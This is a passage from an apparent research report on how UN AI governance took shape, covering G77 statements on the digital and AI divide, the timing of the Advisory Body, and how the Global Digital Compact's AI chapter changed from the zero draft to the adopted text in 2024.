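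The *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), delivered by a Cuban diplomat, warned of a wider digital divide and mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. It said that governments recovering from the pandemic had to divide scarce money between education, health and social protection, and that needing new technology without having equal access to it added to the pressure. The group asked for training, preferential access to advanced technology and an end to "discriminatory restrictions". It was open to norms and regulatory standards for AI, but as a way to speed up development.

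That September, the leaders of G77 countries met in Havana to discuss science, technology and innovation. Their declaration does not mention AI. According to Digital Watch's commentary, *Havana declaration*, the reason is unclear, but the leaders may have feared that AI would draw attention away from the digital divide.

By February 2024 the G77 wanted AI in the Compact. The co-facilitators had left the AI section as a placeholder in their outline while other talks went on. In the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), a Ugandan diplomat asked why, and said that negotiations on an Assembly resolution should not pre-empt the Compact. The group wanted equal participation by all countries, a leading role for the UN in governing AI, and transfers of technology and knowledge. So the G77 did want international governance of AI, probably in part because its members have most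 of the votes at the UN and few seats elsewhere.

In January 2025 states began negotiating how the Scientific Panel would work. An Iraqi diplomat read out the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), much of which repeated material from twenty months earlier.

| May 2023, on AI in the Compact | January 2025, on the Scientific Panel |
|---|---|
| "the persistent digital divide needs to be considered" | "we must consider the ongoing issue of the digital divide" |
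| "not everyone has equal access to the benefits" | "not everyone has equal access to its benefits" |
| "a further widening of the digital divide" | "further widens the digital divide" |

The G77 hoped the panel would help countries take advantage of AI's opportunities, and did not ask for an assessment of AI's dangers. When the Assembly created the panel that August, the G77 described capacity-building as "first and foremost" among its core priorities. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered at the first Global Dialogue, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue".

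This is strong evidence of the G77's position but weaker evidence of what each member thinks, because all 134 governments have to accept a joint statement and reusing an agreed sentence saves them from negotiating a new one. Ecuador and Mozambique, both members, had raised existential danger when speaking for themselves in the Security Council. The joint wording has also changed a little. In September 2025 the G77 wanted scientific advice to help countries "manage risks" as well as seize opportunities. By 2026 it considered human oversight and safeguards against bias essential, but added that poorer countries would need practical support to apply them.

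### From "digital divide" to "AI divide"

Scholars have described how one divide grew out of the other. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, write about countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that the world economy has marginalised. They begin with primary schools, citing an estimate that 70 per cent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Few of these children will become engineers, and the universities that train engineers often lack powerful computers and specialist teachers. Many of the best graduates then leave for better-paid work abroad.

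The remaining researchers face costs that even rich universities cannot afford, since training a leading model may cost $1 billion by 2027. Poor internet connections also make local data hard to collect, so foreign companies train their models mostly on the languages and habits of people elsewhere. Governments end up depending on systems that are poorly suited to their countries.

UN texts treat the AI divide as part of the older digital divide. The American resolution of 2024 and China's resolution 78/311 make the same promise about "artificial intelligence and other digital divides." Carme Artigas and James Manyika, who co-chaired the Advisory Body, argued in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI’s potential for all through global collaboration* that wider participation in governance was crucial to preventing an AI divide. Guterres called for "locked-in access for developing countries" when he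 opened the Global Dialogue, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

A phone and cheap data can put a person on the right side of the digital divide, but the AI divide also concerns influence over the technology, which matters for governance. A country where everybody uses a chatbot may still have no influence over how it works. The G77 made this distinction in 2026 when it described the next AI divide as one in "the capacity to shape technology". The theory of simple absorption tends to miss that this is a claim to power over AI as well as a request for access to it.

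When governments in these countries write about AI risk, they often have different risks in mind from those discussed at Bletchley. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji list its four kinds of risk:

- harm to the environment, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies;
- faults in AI systems and their use, such as bias and poor data protection;
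- structural harm, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI;
- threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

Nothing in their summary concerns AI that escapes human control. Peru is a similar case. According to *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, Peru had one of only three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, alongside those of China and the European Union. The institute found that Peru's law was mainly about economic growth and national development, with less attention to safety.

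### The seven countries and the 118

The best-known figure in this debate comes from the Advisory Body's final report. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven initiatives outside the UN that spanned more than one region:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024);
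- a statement by G7 ministers (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the ministerial declaration from the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024).

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none.

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
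| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

Seven was the most countries that could have joined every initiative in the sample, because it included a G7 statement and only G7 members can be party to one. Two more countries had joined the other six initiatives, so without the G7 statement, nine countries would have joined them all.

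The figure of 118 is more reliable, because it excludes any country that joined even one of the seven initiatives. Part of the difference between regions still comes from the choice of initiatives. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, and its drafting group alone probably accounts for most of Europe's good score. But the hosts at Bletchley and Seoul could invite any country, and the table implies that no more than six African countries endorsed either summit's text.

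The figure does not show that developing countries as a whole had no voice. China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria all accepted the Bletchley Declaration, so they are not among the 118. The sample leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation and the two Assembly resolutions, which nearly every government had accepted, as well as regional work such as the African Union's. The figure also counts participation, not influence or commitment. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention, but none had signed it by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji.

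Many governments without a seat in the main international groups were still making AI policy at home. The Igarapé Institute counted 734 AI policies, strategies, laws and voluntary commitments up to 2024, including some by companies and non-profits. The share from developing countries rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2024. Sub-Saharan Africa produced three of these documents in the five years to 2019 and about twelve in the next five. The institute warns that its data has gaps, and most of the documents are not binding.

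Both sides of the argument about safety can cite the 118 countries that had no part in any of the seven texts. A government that wants computing power can complain that others wrote the rules without it. Someone worried about catastrophe can point out that two of the seven texts deal with the safety of the most capable models, and that most of the world had no part in them.

### Why a government might put computing power first

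A finance minister can estimate the benefit of spending on AI safety by multiplying the harm the country might suffer by how much the spending lowers the chance of that harm. The harm may be enormous, but a country without an AI developer can reduce its likelihood by close to zero, since its officials can neither inspect a model in California nor order a company to stop training it. Training a hundred engineers brings a smaller but fairly certain benefit. The Igarapé Institute repeats a finding by the Advisory Body that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models is in a developing country, so most of these governments would be trying to control technology that others own.

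Some safety measures would also have drawbacks for developing countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes how many countries must choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. A rule against releasing powerful models openly might reduce misuse, but it would remove the option that leaves these countries least dependent on a foreign company.

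A government may put skills first because it cares about safety, since a country with nobody who can test a model has to rely on the developer's claims that it is safe. The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries' governments, agrees with the G77 that AI is first and foremost a development issue. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for the ability to "test, evaluate and verify" AI systems and for a part in setting safety approaches.

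But a country without an AI industry would still suffer if advanced AI failed. Software crosses borders, and a country with few security engineers would probably recover more slowly from an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals or banks. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI expected bad decisions about AI to have worldwide effects, and argued that excluded countries should take part in governing it. In a note, it gave the practical reason that any future red lines for AI would hold only if every country accepted them, because a developer could otherwise move to one that did not.

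The minister's calculation also changes when governments act together. As a group, 134 states can put the way companies test their models on the UN's agenda, even if no small state could change it alone. A diplomat can also ask for computers and safety research in the same speech, whereas a government cannot spend the same dollar on both. Scarcity therefore explains poorer countries' lack of funding for safety research much better than it explains why their joint statements hardly mention severe risk.

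Some evidence suggests that this silence does not reflect indifference. In the Advisory Body's 2024 survey, specialists from outside the UN's Western group were more worried about unintended autonomous actions by AI than those inside it. But specialists do not set national policy, and in the written submissions before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU (2026).

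### The criticism that the Compact failed development too

Some of the Compact's critics wanted development to come first and denied that it had. In *The Johannesburg Communiqué for a Just Digital Future* (2025), the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups from developing countries, attacked the "unchecked power" of a handful of Silicon Valley firms. The Indian group IT for Change, which hosts the communiqué on its website, makes the same complaint. Both groups argue that giving people access to technology does little for equality while a few companies own it. The Forum later wrote that the spread of connectivity "has not been an equalizer".

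The online magazine Bot Populi made this case during the last stage of the negotiations. The fourth revision of the Compact included the aim of tackling "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", but Bot Populi found no commitments to match it. The draft relied mainly on private investment for infrastructure. Bot Populi expected this to repeat the history of mobile internet, in which companies built networks without making them affordable to everyone. The gap between coverage and use that Guterres had described in 2020 remained in 2023, when 38 per cent of the world's people lived within reach of mobile broadband but did not use it.

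They expected AI to follow the same course. Meta had released a translation model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. The smaller organisations Ghana NLP and Lesan outperformed it in languages such as Amharic, but according to the article, Meta's release still drove investment away from local firms. Under the draft's plan for AI skills, poorer countries would adapt imported models with their own data. Critics saw this as an old pattern in which a country sells a raw material cheaply and buys back the finished product.

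The writers wanted public money instead. They supported publicly owned computing power and a tax on large platform companies, which Guterres himself had proposed. They also wanted each country to decide for itself how data may leave its territory.

The article's evidence on Meta is thin, because it does not say how much investment local firms lost or whether they would have received it otherwise. The concentration is easier to establish, because American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND analysis cited by Lean (2026) in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*. The General Assembly cannot break up a company, and competition law belongs to national governments, as a defender of the Compact could point out, but states could still have pledged money for a shared computing facility.

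These critics did not simply put development ahead of safety. Lean reports that before the Global Dialogue, the Forum and an allied network called for a precautionary approach to AI and a worldwide moratorium on systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Their examples were remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Simon Institute had asked for such a strict measure in its 2023 submission on the Compact. But the Forum was worried about how governments and companies use AI they control, which the safety agenda only partly covers.

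### The information society review of December 2025

The World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, produced the UN's first broad programme for spreading digital technology. The General Assembly reviewed that programme in December 2025, fifteen months after adopting the Compact. If concern about advanced AI had replaced access as the main focus of UN digital policy, the change should have been visible by then.

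In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), states called closing digital divides "a core priority" of the review and gave the subject ten paragraphs of its own, against four for AI. About 74 per cent of the world's people were using the internet, up from the 53.6 per cent Guterres had reported in 2020, but the share was 94 per cent in high-income countries and 23 per cent in low-income ones.

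Two of the four AI paragraphs deal with capacity-building, including a fellowship for government officials. The other two note the Compact's approach to AI and the creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Elsewhere, states recognised a need for human oversight and "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", without saying what those risks were.

This test is biased towards the view that little had changed, because the summit had always been about access. States had also just created two bodies for AI, so they had less reason to discuss it at length in the review. The review is good evidence that access still led the UN's general digital policy, but it cannot show how much governments cared about AI safety in the forums set aside for AI.

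The WSIS+20 outcome document also gives the market-power critics some support. In it, the UN General Assembly repeated that fair inclusion requires efforts to tackle concentrated market power, but again included no measure to do so. Over successive drafts, the language on digital divides became firmer while the provisions on funding became weaker. The first revision used "closing" divides where the earlier draft had mostly used "bridging", and invited the Secretary-General to consider a task force on finance that would report to the Assembly's next session, according to *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025) from CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy. The second revision dropped a reference to Guterres's report on paying for AI capacity-building, according to CADE's *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released*. In the adopted text,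 the task force is an internal one under ITU that works within existing resources and reports to a UN commission in 2027.

States adopted the document by consensus on 17 December, but several delegations criticised it at the same meeting. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) records that the United States opposed the references to the Compact and the Scientific Panel, and called the AI fellowship an example of "more bureaucracy". The G77 regretted the absence of "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which richer countries accept heavier duties. India said the promises on finance and technology transfer were "largely procedural and deferred to future assessments". The Secretariat gave delegates a cost estimate of about $1.4 million, which covered only items arising from the paragraphs on the Internet Governance Forum because it could not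 price the rest.

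## Did the change begin before ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The four accounts imply different things about what the UN was doing before then and what changed afterward.

If the Secretariat led, its plans for AI should have been well advanced by late 2022 and continued in much the same form. Safety groups could have changed UN documents through private advice from 2019 onwards, but through the public warnings only from March 2023. If governments led, their leaders should have raised AI at the UN before officials began building anything. If development stayed the main subject, ChatGPT should have led states to mention AI more often but ask for much the same things.

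### The first Technology envoy

The Road map of June 2020 promised a Technology envoy and an advisory body on AI. A small digital unit in the office for the UN's 75th anniversary produced the Road map, according to *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021) from PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. Fabrizio Hochschild, the Chilean official who had overseen the anniversary, became the first envoy in January 2021. According to the UN's appointment notice, *Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile*, he was to carry out the Road map, including the AI body.

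Hochschild served for less than two weeks. Guterres put him on leave while UN investigators examined staff complaints accusing him of harassment and abuse of authority, according to Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021). Hochschild denied any wrongdoing. The investigators reported in August 2021, he challenged their findings, and in December he appealed against a decision not to renew his contract. PassBlue's reporter concluded that Guterres apparently could not name a successor until the case ended.

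Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general in the UN's economic and social department, ran the office from February 2021 and became acting envoy in January 2022, according to ITU. In October 2021 the office had three staff besides her. Donations from European countries and foundations paid for most of its work, and its budget lasted only until December.

The office kept reporting on the Road map and prepared a progress update for an Assembly debate, as the United Nations' *PGA Letter Summary of HLD on Digital Cooperation Connectivity* (2021) records. The UN's leadership was still talking mainly about access. In April 2021 the Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, told the Assembly that the digital divide could become "the new face of inequality", according to a United Nations news report. She mentioned AI as a source of both productivity and risks, including exclusion.

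Gill's appointment in June 2022 ended a vacancy of more than sixteen months.

### Why the Advisory Body took until October 2023

Forty months passed between the Road map and the formation of the Advisory Body. The vacancy in the envoy's post is the best documented reason for the delay, though PassBlue does not link the two. The envoy was supposed to carry out the Road map, and an interim head with three staff and no money beyond December was poorly placed to recruit dozens of experts from around the world.

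But the vacancy covers less than half of the forty months. Seven months passed before Hochschild was appointed, and another sixteen passed after Gill arrived. Gill had been in the job nearly six months when ChatGPT came out. Guterres did not commit to convening the body until the summer of 2023. He then wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of that year, which AP's *AI is on the world's mind* called "warp speed, by U.N. standards".

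Gill may have needed his first year to rebuild the office, and he would probably have formed an advisory body eventually even if ChatGPT had not been released. But the hurry of 2023, after a plan had waited three years, is harder to explain without ChatGPT.

The body's task had also changed. In 2020, its three purposes concerned capacity, inclusion and the Sustainable Development Goals, and none mentioned risk. In 2023, it had to study options for governing AI, including a new agency. Gill told AP that "a common understanding of the risks" would be a very important outcome.

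The older purposes remained. In the same interview, Gill wanted discussion of AI to move past "promise and peril" and put access to opportunity "front and center". The Secretariat's supporters can therefore credit it with the plan for a body with mixed membership and a development mission, since both features date from 2020. But the instructions to study risk and design institutions date from 2023, and the Secretariat's earlier plans do not explain them.

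### How often leaders mentioned AI

Diplo, the foundation behind Digital Watch, has tracked what leaders and ministers say about technology in the General Assembly's annual September debate since 2017. Its totals for digital issues in the first four years come from Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 75th session* (2020). Totals for AI alone are available only for 2017 and 2023, so the other entries in the last column are minimums based on Diplo's summaries.

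| Year | Speeches on digital issues | Speeches on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47 | 2 or 3 |
| 2018 | 63 | At least 2 (Guterres and France) |
| 2019 | 84 | At least 2 (Guterres and Slovenia) |
| 2020 | 76 of 176 | At least 6 |
| 2021 | "Much less" than in earlier years | Not among the three main digital topics |
| 2022 | 92 | "Only a few" |
| 2023 | 94 | 39 |
| 2024 | No total | At least 29 |

The early mentions of AI were brief and varied. In 2019 Slovenia quoted an estimate that AI would do up to 80 per cent of future work, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 74th session* (2019). In 2020 six speakers mentioned AI, including France. Spain and the Czech Republic described uses of AI at home, while Romania, Slovenia and the Holy See wanted ethical principles for it. In 2021 the leading digital topics were cybersecurity, false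 information and the digital divide, as Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital @ UNGA 76* (2021) shows.

Two months before ChatGPT, the Philippines called for legal rules against turning AI into a weapon, and Rwanda spoke of AI's potential for peacebuilding and counter-terrorism (Digital Watch Observatory's *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022)). Digital Watch Observatory's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023) later found that AI had not been "a dominant topic" and gave only these two examples of countries discussing it.

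Speeches on digital issues nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and barely rose in 2023. Speeches on AI jumped from a few to 39 in 2023 alone. Most of the leaders who took up AI that year would probably have spoken about technology anyway, and ChatGPT changed which technology they chose. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) also attributes most of the rise in AI speeches to ChatGPT. But by September 2023 leaders had also seen the open letters, the Security Council debate and the announcement of the British summit, and a count of speeches cannot separate the effect of these events from that of ChatGPT, which set them off.

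Several features of the counts call for care:

- One passing mention counts as much as a whole speech about AI.
- Diplo's researchers worked with an AI system in 2023, and their categories changed over the years.
- AP found "more than 20" speakers on AI in 2023, well below Diplo's 39.
- AP also counted three speakers in 2017 where Natorski has two. Guterres may account for the difference. He told the Assembly in 2023 that only two other leaders had mentioned AI in 2017, according to the transcripts in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*.
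- The figure for 2024 is the number of member states named under the AI heading in Digital Watch Observatory's *79th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 79)* (2024). More states mentioned AI under other headings, so it does not show a fall from 2023.

None of this removes the jump, since even AP's lower figure is far above "a few".

Speeches are also an imperfect guide to policy, since a government could be preparing a major proposal on AI without its leader mentioning the subject in New York. Digital Watch Observatory's *Digital on Day 3 of UNGA78* (2023) summarizes what China and France said in each debate from 2017. France spoke about AI in 2018 and 2020 but raised no digital issues in 2022 or 2023. None of the entries for China mentions AI, and its speaker did not address digital issues in September 2023, a month before China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative.

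The counts are still evidence against the claim that governments led the change. Few leaders raised AI in the years when the Secretariat proposed an advisory body on it, and when the number rose sharply, leaders were reacting to the same events as everyone else.

### The submissions of early 2023

The written contributions on the Compact could show whether outsiders cared about advanced AI before the public warnings began. The best evidence about these contributions is the Simon Institute's review of the ones submitted by 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The institute gave no percentages but called AI regulation a vast topic on which the process had "received many strong submissions".

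AI was therefore already a common subject, even if few contributors had discussed foundation models. Its popularity is weak evidence of ChatGPT's influence, because Guterres had put AI regulation on the list of topics in 2021 and contributors were responding to that list. The institute's own paper is stronger evidence, because it already used ChatGPT as its example of an advanced system. Still, one organisation's reading of other people's papers is a small sample, and the institute had an interest in finding a gap it could fill.

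### What the UN would have done without ChatGPT

To judge whether the UN's own preparations were enough, one has to imagine that no chatbot like ChatGPT reached the public before September 2024. If OpenAI alone had held back its chatbot, a rival's would probably have caused a similar stir within a year or so, since several companies were building large language models, and the Compact might have come out much the same.

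#### An AI chapter

Without ChatGPT, the Compact would almost certainly still have covered AI. Guterres had listed AI regulation among six subjects for the Compact fourteen months before ChatGPT's launch, and the co-facilitators had taken charge of the talks the month before the launch. According to Digital Watch's timeline, all six subjects were still under discussion in 2023. UNESCO's member states had also shown in 2021 that nearly every government could accept a long text on AI.

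The chapter might have been shorter, and it might have covered other new technologies as well as AI. Its content would probably have resembled UNESCO's Recommendation, mostly covering bias, human rights and the needs of poorer countries. This is the best supported of the three answers because it is based on what officials and governments had already done.

#### A scientific panel

A panel on AI was possible without ChatGPT, but unlikely by 2024. The idea went back to at least 2018, but none of the UN's main digital policy papers up to May 2023 proposed one. By then ChatGPT had been out for six months and officials were already writing about existential risk, so they are unlikely to have been close to proposing a panel before its release.

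The case for a panel grew stronger during 2023. That September, the co-facilitators' summary of their consultations referred to a "need to further a common understanding of the risks" of AI, nearly the same phrase Gill used with AP that month. A panel of scientists makes more sense when governments do not know how dangerous a technology is; it would not have solved the problems of coordination and representation that Guterres raised in 2020. In December, the Advisory Body proposed an expert process under the mandate it had received that year.

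An advisory body formed on the 2020 plan could have reached the same idea on its own, since its members would have included academics who knew the climate panel. Confidence in this answer is therefore moderate. Such a body seems more likely to have proposed a panel in time for the Compact's review in 2027 than for its adoption in 2024.

#### Language on severe risk

Without ChatGPT, the Compact's drafters would very probably have had no UN language on severe risk from AI to draw on. In September 2018, Guterres told the General Assembly that AI was helping with translation and medical diagnosis (quoted in Digital Watch Observatory, *References to digital policy made by the UN Secretary General*, 2021). In January 2022, the Assembly's president, Abdulla Shahid, praised what AI could do for health care, education and the Sustainable Development Goals (*Remarks by H.E. Mr. Abdulla Shahid*, 2022).

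One earlier statement, by María Fernanda Espinosa Garcés, the Assembly's president in 2018 and 2019, comes closer. She said that AI needed robust regulation because of its risks "for the future of humanity". She did not say what those risks were, and her surrounding remarks were about internet access, privacy and affordable technology.

Despite years of advice from safety researchers, no major UN report on digital policy before ChatGPT had linked AI to existential risk. Guterres did so within six months of ChatGPT's release. The researchers' arguments had hardly changed, but their audience had used a system that made them easier to believe. ChatGPT was probably not enough by itself, since Guterres relied on the warnings of well-known scientists, but without it far fewer people would have listened to those scientists.

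Even after ChatGPT's launch, few governments adopted this language. Digital Watch Observatory's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023) lists four states under the question of whether AI is an existential threat: Britain, Israel, Malta, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Britain's speaker warned of "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", and Israel's warned of machines that might one day control people. Malta's place on the list is doubtful, because the person who compiled the transcripts of that year's speeches considered its speaker "completely dismissive" of the danger. At most, about one in ten speeches on AI that September raised the possibility of an existential threat, ten months after the launch and four months after the statement on extinction.

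## Whose proposals reached the Global Digital Compact?

On 1 April 2024, about six months after that debate, UN delegations received a draft that would create a world scientific panel on AI, and they spent nearly six months revising it. Comparing the drafts with the earlier letters, reports and resolutions shows which ideas got into the Compact, when, and what was left of them in the final text. The drafts are weaker evidence of who asked for each change, because the co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, did not mark which governments had wanted it.

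### From the zero draft to the summit

The zero draft, which Digital Watch reproduces in full, had nine paragraphs on AI and other emerging technologies. In them the co-facilitators proposed the panel, an annual dialogue on AI governance, and a fund that would launch in 2025 with a target of $100 million. They issued revision 1 on 15 May, with changes to every chapter, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024). They issued revision 2 on 26 June, with lighter language in some places and stronger language in others, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024).

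The co-facilitators hoped that revision 3 would be the last. They sent it to governments on Friday 12 July, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), and put it under a silence procedure. Delegations had until 3 p.m. New York time the following Tuesday to object, as ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) records. Global Radar's blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) reports that the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia all objected.

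Rich and poor countries objected at the same time, so the broken silence does not show that either group disliked the AI chapter. Delegations may have objected to different paragraphs, or to the same paragraph for opposite reasons. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by the internet policy research group DNSRF, quotes one government official who thought it fair to assume that the objections covered "most issues of importance to us". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) names cross-border data flows and military uses of technology as subjects on which states clashed.

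The UN had published the earlier drafts but not this one, which outsiders knew only from a leak. From July, only member states could take part in the negotiations. Gill's office held one more open consultation on 22 August, which DNSRF found "rather uneventful". Speakers had two minutes each.

An unofficial copy of revision 4 reached outsiders on 28 August. Many of its changes concerned the internet, including weaker language on shutdowns. In a message quoted by Paul (2024), Fiona Alexander, who was following the talks, told a mailing list that the AI panel and dialogue remained. The co-facilitators changed only two more paragraphs, neither about AI, before passing the text to the President of the General Assembly. According to Jordan Carter's reply to Alexander (2024), in *Latest on GDC*, one change concerned internet shutdowns and the other replaced "abuse" with "exploitation". In the same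 exchange, a US State Department official wrote that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact. They were busy with the Pact for the Future, to which states would annex the Compact.

The AI chapter was settled by early September, but its adoption was still uncertain. Guterres went into the meeting on 22 September with three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. Russia had proposed an amendment to the Pact declaring that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria co-sponsored it, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) also lists Venezuela.

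The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed 143 to seven, with 15 abstentions. States then adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus. China had abstained on the motion, but its foreign ministry welcomed the Compact the next day and called the UN the "main channel" for global digital governance, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation.

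Russia dissociated itself from the consensus on both texts. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, cited disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN human rights office as particular reasons, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Neither has much to do with AI. The vote shows that most governments wanted the package to pass and that African governments in particular were ready to defend it, but it was not a vote on the AI chapter itself.

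### The AI passages, draft by draft

The table combines revision 3 with the adopted text because the points compared here did not change between them.

| | Zero draft, 1 April | Revision 1, 15 May | Revision 2, 26 June | Revision 3, 11 July, and adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth objective | "Govern" emerging technologies, including AI | "Strengthen" or "enhance" international governance of them | "Enhance" international governance of them | "Enhance" international governance of AI |
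| Subject of the panel | AI | AI and emerging technologies | AI | AI |
| Panel's reports | Every six months, plus early warning | No interval or early warning | Every year | No interval |
| Common assessment methods | Panel supports their development | Panel contributes to them and to mitigation measures | No mention | No mention |
| Meeting on AI governance | Annual, with AI safety institutes | Annual, for officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Annual, for member states | For governments and others, no interval |
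| Shared rules | Safety standards and risk management | The same | The same | Best practices and common understanding |
| UN's role | "Central" | "Vital" | "Critical" | "Important" |
| Fund for AI | $100 million | $100 million | No amount | Financing options |
| Uses of the word "safety" in the chapter | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

#### The fifth objective

Digital Watch describes the May change as one from "govern" to "enhance international governance of" emerging technologies, but its copy of revision 1 has "strengthen" in the list of objectives and "enhance" in the chapter heading. The co-facilitators settled on "enhance" in June.

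With the new verb, states promise less. Governing a technology means setting rules for it, but states can enhance governance by improving arrangements they already have. Every version of the chapter, including the adopted one, still contains the promise to "govern AI in the public interest", so the change matters less than it seems.

#### The panel's subject and tasks

The panel's remit covered only AI in April, expanded to include "emerging technologies" in May, and returned to AI alone in June. The narrowing helped those worried about AI, since a panel on all new technologies would also have had to cover subjects such as biotechnology and quantum computing.

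The panel's loss of its task on common assessment methods was a setback for the safety agenda. Two governments that test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon can compare their results only if they ask similar questions and score the answers the same way. Under the zero draft, the panel would have supported shared methods, definitions and categories for such work. Revision 1 added "mitigation measures", which would have let the panel also help work out what to do about a risk. In revision 2, the panel would only help identify gaps in knowledge and "emerging opportunities and challenges".

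In June, revision 2 also changed the panel's aim, replacing the scientific "consensus" on AI mentioned in the first two drafts with scientific "understanding". A panel can promote understanding by setting out a disagreement that its members would have to settle to reach consensus. That spring, the US government had told the Advisory Body that AI researchers did not agree even on what counted as evidence. The new word fits that argument, though other delegations may have wanted the change too.

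#### The disappearance of the safety institutes

The zero draft's strongest link to the AI safety agenda was its clause on the dialogue. The co-facilitators wanted the dialogue to include experts from government AI safety institutes, which Britain, the United States and a few others had set up to test advanced models. They also wanted it to promote standards on non-military AI safety that came out of "national AI Safety Summits", a clear reference to the process Britain had begun at Bletchley.

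In May the proposed dialogue was renamed an International Contact Group, with safety still a central task. By the end of June it was called a dialogue again, and the clause on it did not mention safety, risk management or the summits. In July the promise to support interoperable safety standards and risk management was also removed from the Compact.

One plausible reason is that most countries had no safety institute. A forum built around such institutes would have given the most prominent seats to the countries that had them, and the G77 had asked in February for equal participation. Revision 2 matches that request quite closely, calling for the "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries", and for geographic balance on the panel. The drafts give no reasons, so this explanation is inferred from their timing and wording.

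#### A general loss of firm commitments

The Compact lost its firmest development commitments in the same weeks that it lost its safety tasks, which weakens the case that hostility to the safety agenda explains the loss of safety terms. The zero draft set a minimum internet speed of 10 megabits per second, which was dropped in June. A target to keep the price of broadband below 2 per cent of the average income of the poorest 40 per cent of a country's people lasted until July. The goal that 80 per cent of people should have basic digital skills became "maximum coverage".

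The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) still included a few firm figures, such as the aim of a 50 per cent increase in financing for development data. Some changes also strengthened the AI chapter. In June, for example, the co-facilitators added a promise to promote "robust human oversight of AI systems", which remained in the adopted text. Oversight is relevant to loss of control, but states did not say what it would require for the most capable systems.

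### The expert panel, from proposal to final text

The panel is the best test of authorship because so many people had proposed one.

| Date | Document | Provision for an expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | FLI's submission | Consensus assessments by AI experts, "much like" the IPCC |
| May 2023 | Guterres's policy brief | None |
| December 2023 | Advisory Body's interim report | An expert-led process "similar to the IPCC", reporting perhaps every six months |
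| April 2024 | Zero draft | A panel reporting every six months |
| June 2024 | Revision 2 | An annual report and fewer tasks |
| September 2024 | Adopted Compact | An independent panel, with details to follow |

#### From FLI to the Advisory Body

The link between FLI's letter and the interim report rests on resemblance. Both used the climate panel as their model, and FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn sat on the Advisory Body, so the idea could have reached it through him. But Kemp and colleagues had proposed an intergovernmental panel to the UN years earlier, and Guterres had named the IPCC as a possible model in the Security Council in July 2023. Any of the Advisory Body's 39 members could have thought of it without reading FLI's letter. The office that received the letter also left the idea out of the May 2023 brief, which counts against direct influence.

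#### From the Advisory Body to the zero draft

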